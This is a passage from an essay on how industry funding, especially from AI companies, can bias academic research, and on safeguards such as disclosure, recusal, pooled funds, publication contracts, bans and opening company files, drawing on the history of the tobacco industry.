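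Disclosure is still worth having, because researchers can't measure a funding effect without knowing who paid for what.

### The philosophers' letter

In July 2026 the philosophers of science O'Connor and Callender asked philosophy journals to require authors to disclose ties to industry, especially AI companies. They reported in *Time for Philosophy’s COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026) that their open letter had about 170 signatures. O'Connor, who also worked on the studies of industry ties in technology research, says such ties have grown greatly in philosophy over the past five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026).

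Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026) calls for disclosure of jobs, paid and unpaid consulting, grants, investments, access to a company's data or models, and close personal relationships with its employees. Including access makes sense for AI, where permission to study an unreleased model can be worth more to a researcher than a grant.

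In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Kumar (2026) accepts such a disclosure rule for philosophers in principle, though he thinks its clause on personal relationships is too broad. He argues that readers can't fully rely on judging an argument for themselves, because a philosopher can answer weak objections at length and dismiss strong ones in a sentence, or choose a question that suits the funder.

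Kumar's main complaint is that the letter misses a bigger bias in the opposite direction. He argues that most work in AI ethics is hostile to AI because journals and grant committees reward philosophers for finding problems. He also says the Mellon Foundation, which put social justice first in all its grantmaking from 2020, has a near monopoly on humanities funding. Callender replied that a few industry-funded authors can have a huge effect, as they did on climate policy. Both could be right, though Kumar offers no count of papers to support his claim about the field. His point about Mellon is a good reason to apply the rule to every funder, as he says the letter itself recommends. He discloses that a grant from the John Templeton Foundation supported his essay.

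Patrick Lin, who signed the letter and also has industry ties, worried about the paperwork and asked whether a philosopher must report a company-paid trip to a conference. O'Connor thought so, while Lin said few academics see travel as a conflict. Callender pointed out that drug companies once flew doctors to the Bahamas. Journals could settle most of these questions by setting a minimum value for disclosure.

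Others asked what would come after disclosure. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to disclosure but would object if journals refused to review industry-funded papers. Callender answered that the letter asks only for transparency, though he favours cutting ties in special cases such as tobacco. Kumar isn't reassured, arguing that if the signatories really think AI companies are like tobacco companies, a note at the end of an article won't satisfy them. The letter does say that journals "may wish to do more than require disclosure". But the prospect of a ban isn't a reason to oppose disclosure, because critics can oppose a ban if someone proposes one.

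### Recusal of editors and reviewers

Lin also asked whether the rule should cover editors and reviewers. There is no obvious reason to exclude them, since they decide what appears. Under a recusal rule, they would step aside from any paper that could help or hurt their funder. This would stop companies from influencing a journal through people they have paid, but only if the journal knows about the payments. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals stop using reviewers who hide their ties. No known study has measured whether recusal changes what journals publish.

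A strict rule would also make reviewers hard to find. In the Grey Hoodie study, 58% of the AI professors with known funding records had taken company money. If the same were true of qualified reviewers, an editor would have to consider about seven people to find three who had not (3 ÷ 0.42). Excluding only those with ties to the company under study would be easier, but it would allow reviewers who work for its rivals.

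### Pooled funds

Companies can also pay into a common fund and let independent people choose the grants. Researchers then don't lose their next grant because their results annoyed one company, and no company can pick the researchers whose methods suit it. Gilmore and colleagues favour a tax on industry that an independent body would spend. They say such funds already exist, but they don't compare the resulting research with other work. The closest evidence is the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors paid from a central pool reported pollution more honestly, though the experiment made other changes too.

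Pooling companies' money is not enough to protect research from their influence. Rival cigarette companies jointly funded the Council for Tobacco Research, and it served them well because the industry kept its influence over what the money supported. A pooled fund run by an independent panel can still narrow a field to what the panel prefers, but those preferences need not match the companies' interests.

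A small levy could pay for a lot of research. Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, while the US government spent $267 million on misinformation research over four years, or about $67 million a year. A 0.15% levy on Meta's research and development spending would raise about as much each year. A company can't cancel a tax after an unwelcome result, although it can lobby to have the tax cut.

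### Contracts that guarantee publication

A university can refuse any grant that doesn't let its researchers publish whatever they find. A good contract gives the funder a deadline for comments, lists the few things the funder may remove, and lets researchers say when the funder has removed something. These terms make it harder for a funder to suppress a result.

Little is known about how often contracts fall short. Fabbri, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*, surveyed 20 researchers who attended a training session at the University of Bath. Of the seven who answered a question about limits on publishing, three mentioned the funder's control over what was published, but the sample is too small to estimate how common such control is. The session left participants more confident about handling corporate money,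 and they remained so three months later, but nobody checked whether they then negotiated better contracts.

Funders can weaken the wording of an agreement, as Philip Morris International's pledge to its foundation showed. They can also limit the data researchers receive, which a publication clause may not cover. Meta is giving four laboratories data on teenage users through the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research. The project uses registered reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study whatever the results. But according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the laboratories aren't allowed to request the posts that the teenagers saw. Without those posts, they can't investigate a finding by Meta's own researchers that content adjacent to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.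 Protecting teenagers' privacy may be a good reason for the restriction, though secure facilities like those used for census data could also protect it.

A contract with an AI company should specify the data and model versions researchers will get, as well as their right to publish.

### Bans on industry money

A stricter safeguard is to ban a funder's money altogether. *How research institutions are protecting themselves from the tobacco industry's fake science* (2025) found 23 universities with policies on tobacco money, of which 18 strictly prohibit it. Others allow exceptions in some disciplines. The study looked for institutions that had policies, so it can't show what share of all universities ban the money. It also did not measure whether bans improved research.

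Companies have evaded funding bans by paying through intermediaries. A university that refused money from Philip Morris could still have accepted it from the contract research company that passed on Philip Morris's money in Japan. Bans therefore need to cover indirect funding, and someone has to check for it.

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's interests. Gilmore and colleagues credit the rule with much of the progress against smoking, and note that Britain has both strong tobacco policies and one of the best records of applying it. But a government that is serious about smoking would probably do both, so Britain's example is weak evidence that the rule caused the progress. Gilmore and colleagues also report that tobacco companies now work through front groups and approach ministries that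 know little about the rule.

### Limits on conference sponsorship

Conferences matter more in computer science than in most fields, because researchers publish much of their best work at them. Princeton CITP looked at the sponsors of 25 leading conferences between 2019 and 2021. Six of the ten sponsors that supported the most conferences were Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind. In 2021, one conference offered 34 benefits to anyone who gave $50,000 or more. Benefits at various conferences included private meeting rooms, advertising and access to lists of job seekers.

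Thomas Dietterich, who has helped to run such conferences, replied that none of this shows control over research. He said the conferences he knew covered their core costs from registration fees and spent company money on extras such as student travel, so they could survive without it. If that is typical, organisers could cap each company's contribution and keep sponsors away from prizes and the programme at little cost. A cap would have to count Google and DeepMind as one donor. But nobody has shown that sponsorship affects which papers a conference accepts, so the benefit might also be small.

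### Opening the files

Lawsuits exposed what tobacco executives wrote to one another, and states made the release of documents a condition of settling. None of these safeguards would have revealed that correspondence. The 1998 settlement with the states also closed the Council for Tobacco Research, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Tobacco Institute. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had committed fraud, barred them from recreating the three bodies, and extended their duty to publish documents.

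Closing the bodies ended three channels of influence but not the practice of funding research through a separate organisation, of which the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World is a later example. Closure also ends any good research a body supports, so it should require strong proof of deception. No one has produced such proof against an organisation that funds AI research.

Several legal powers could open AI companies' files:

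| Power | What it can produce | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery in a lawsuit | Emails, memos and test results relevant to the case | Judges can seal documents, and a settlement may keep them secret |
| A settlement with state attorneys general | A public archive, if the states insist on one | The states need a strong case first |
| A subpoena from Congress | Documents on any subject it could legislate on | Politicians choose what to publish |
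| An order from the US Federal Trade Commission | Answers and documents without a lawsuit | The commission must protect trade secrets |
| A request under the European Union's AI Act | Technical documents about general-purpose models | Regulators must keep much of the material confidential |

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. Such orders can inform regulators quickly, but only a settlement like the tobacco industry's is likely to give historians a large, searchable archive of company documents. Lawyers who sue AI companies could ask for such an archive as a condition of settling.

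The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires large online platforms to give researchers some data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues welcome this but say it is not yet clear how effective it will be. Where there is evidence of suppression, they propose that governments require technology companies to release internal research after a set period. They admit that this might lead companies to avoid doing the research at all, as a tobacco lawyer recommended in 1986. A public register that listed each experiment without its results would discourage research less, and outsiders could still see how many studies were never published.

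### What the safeguards cost

Bak-Coleman and colleagues, among the harshest critics of industry influence, don't want a complete firewall between companies and universities. Companies have data that nobody else can supply, and academics who work with them can improve products that millions of people use. A university that refused all help from AI companies could study only publicly available models and data. One of the Bath researchers said corporate money had paid for work that would otherwise have been impossible.

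Where public money is scarce, a ban on company money would give the remaining funders more power. Suppose a field gets $40 million from companies, $40 million from one philanthropist and $20 million from the government. If universities refuse the company money, the philanthropist's share rises from 40% to 67%. The field would be free of commercial pressure but much more dependent on one person's opinions.

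Some safeguards can favour companies over their critics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that journals often let companies publish experiments on users without the ethical approval that academics need. Journals may also prefer papers that share their data, but academics who get data from a platform often can't share it. A journal should ask who imposed the secrecy before it penalises an author for not sharing data.

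Rules written for corporate funding usually miss money from donors and advocacy groups, which also creates conflicts of interest. Journals can ask authors to disclose all these ties on the same form, but they have no power over reports that advocacy groups publish on their own websites. Funders do have that power. A company or philanthropy could require every recipient to name it in anything the grant pays for, and the funder could publish the full contract itself.
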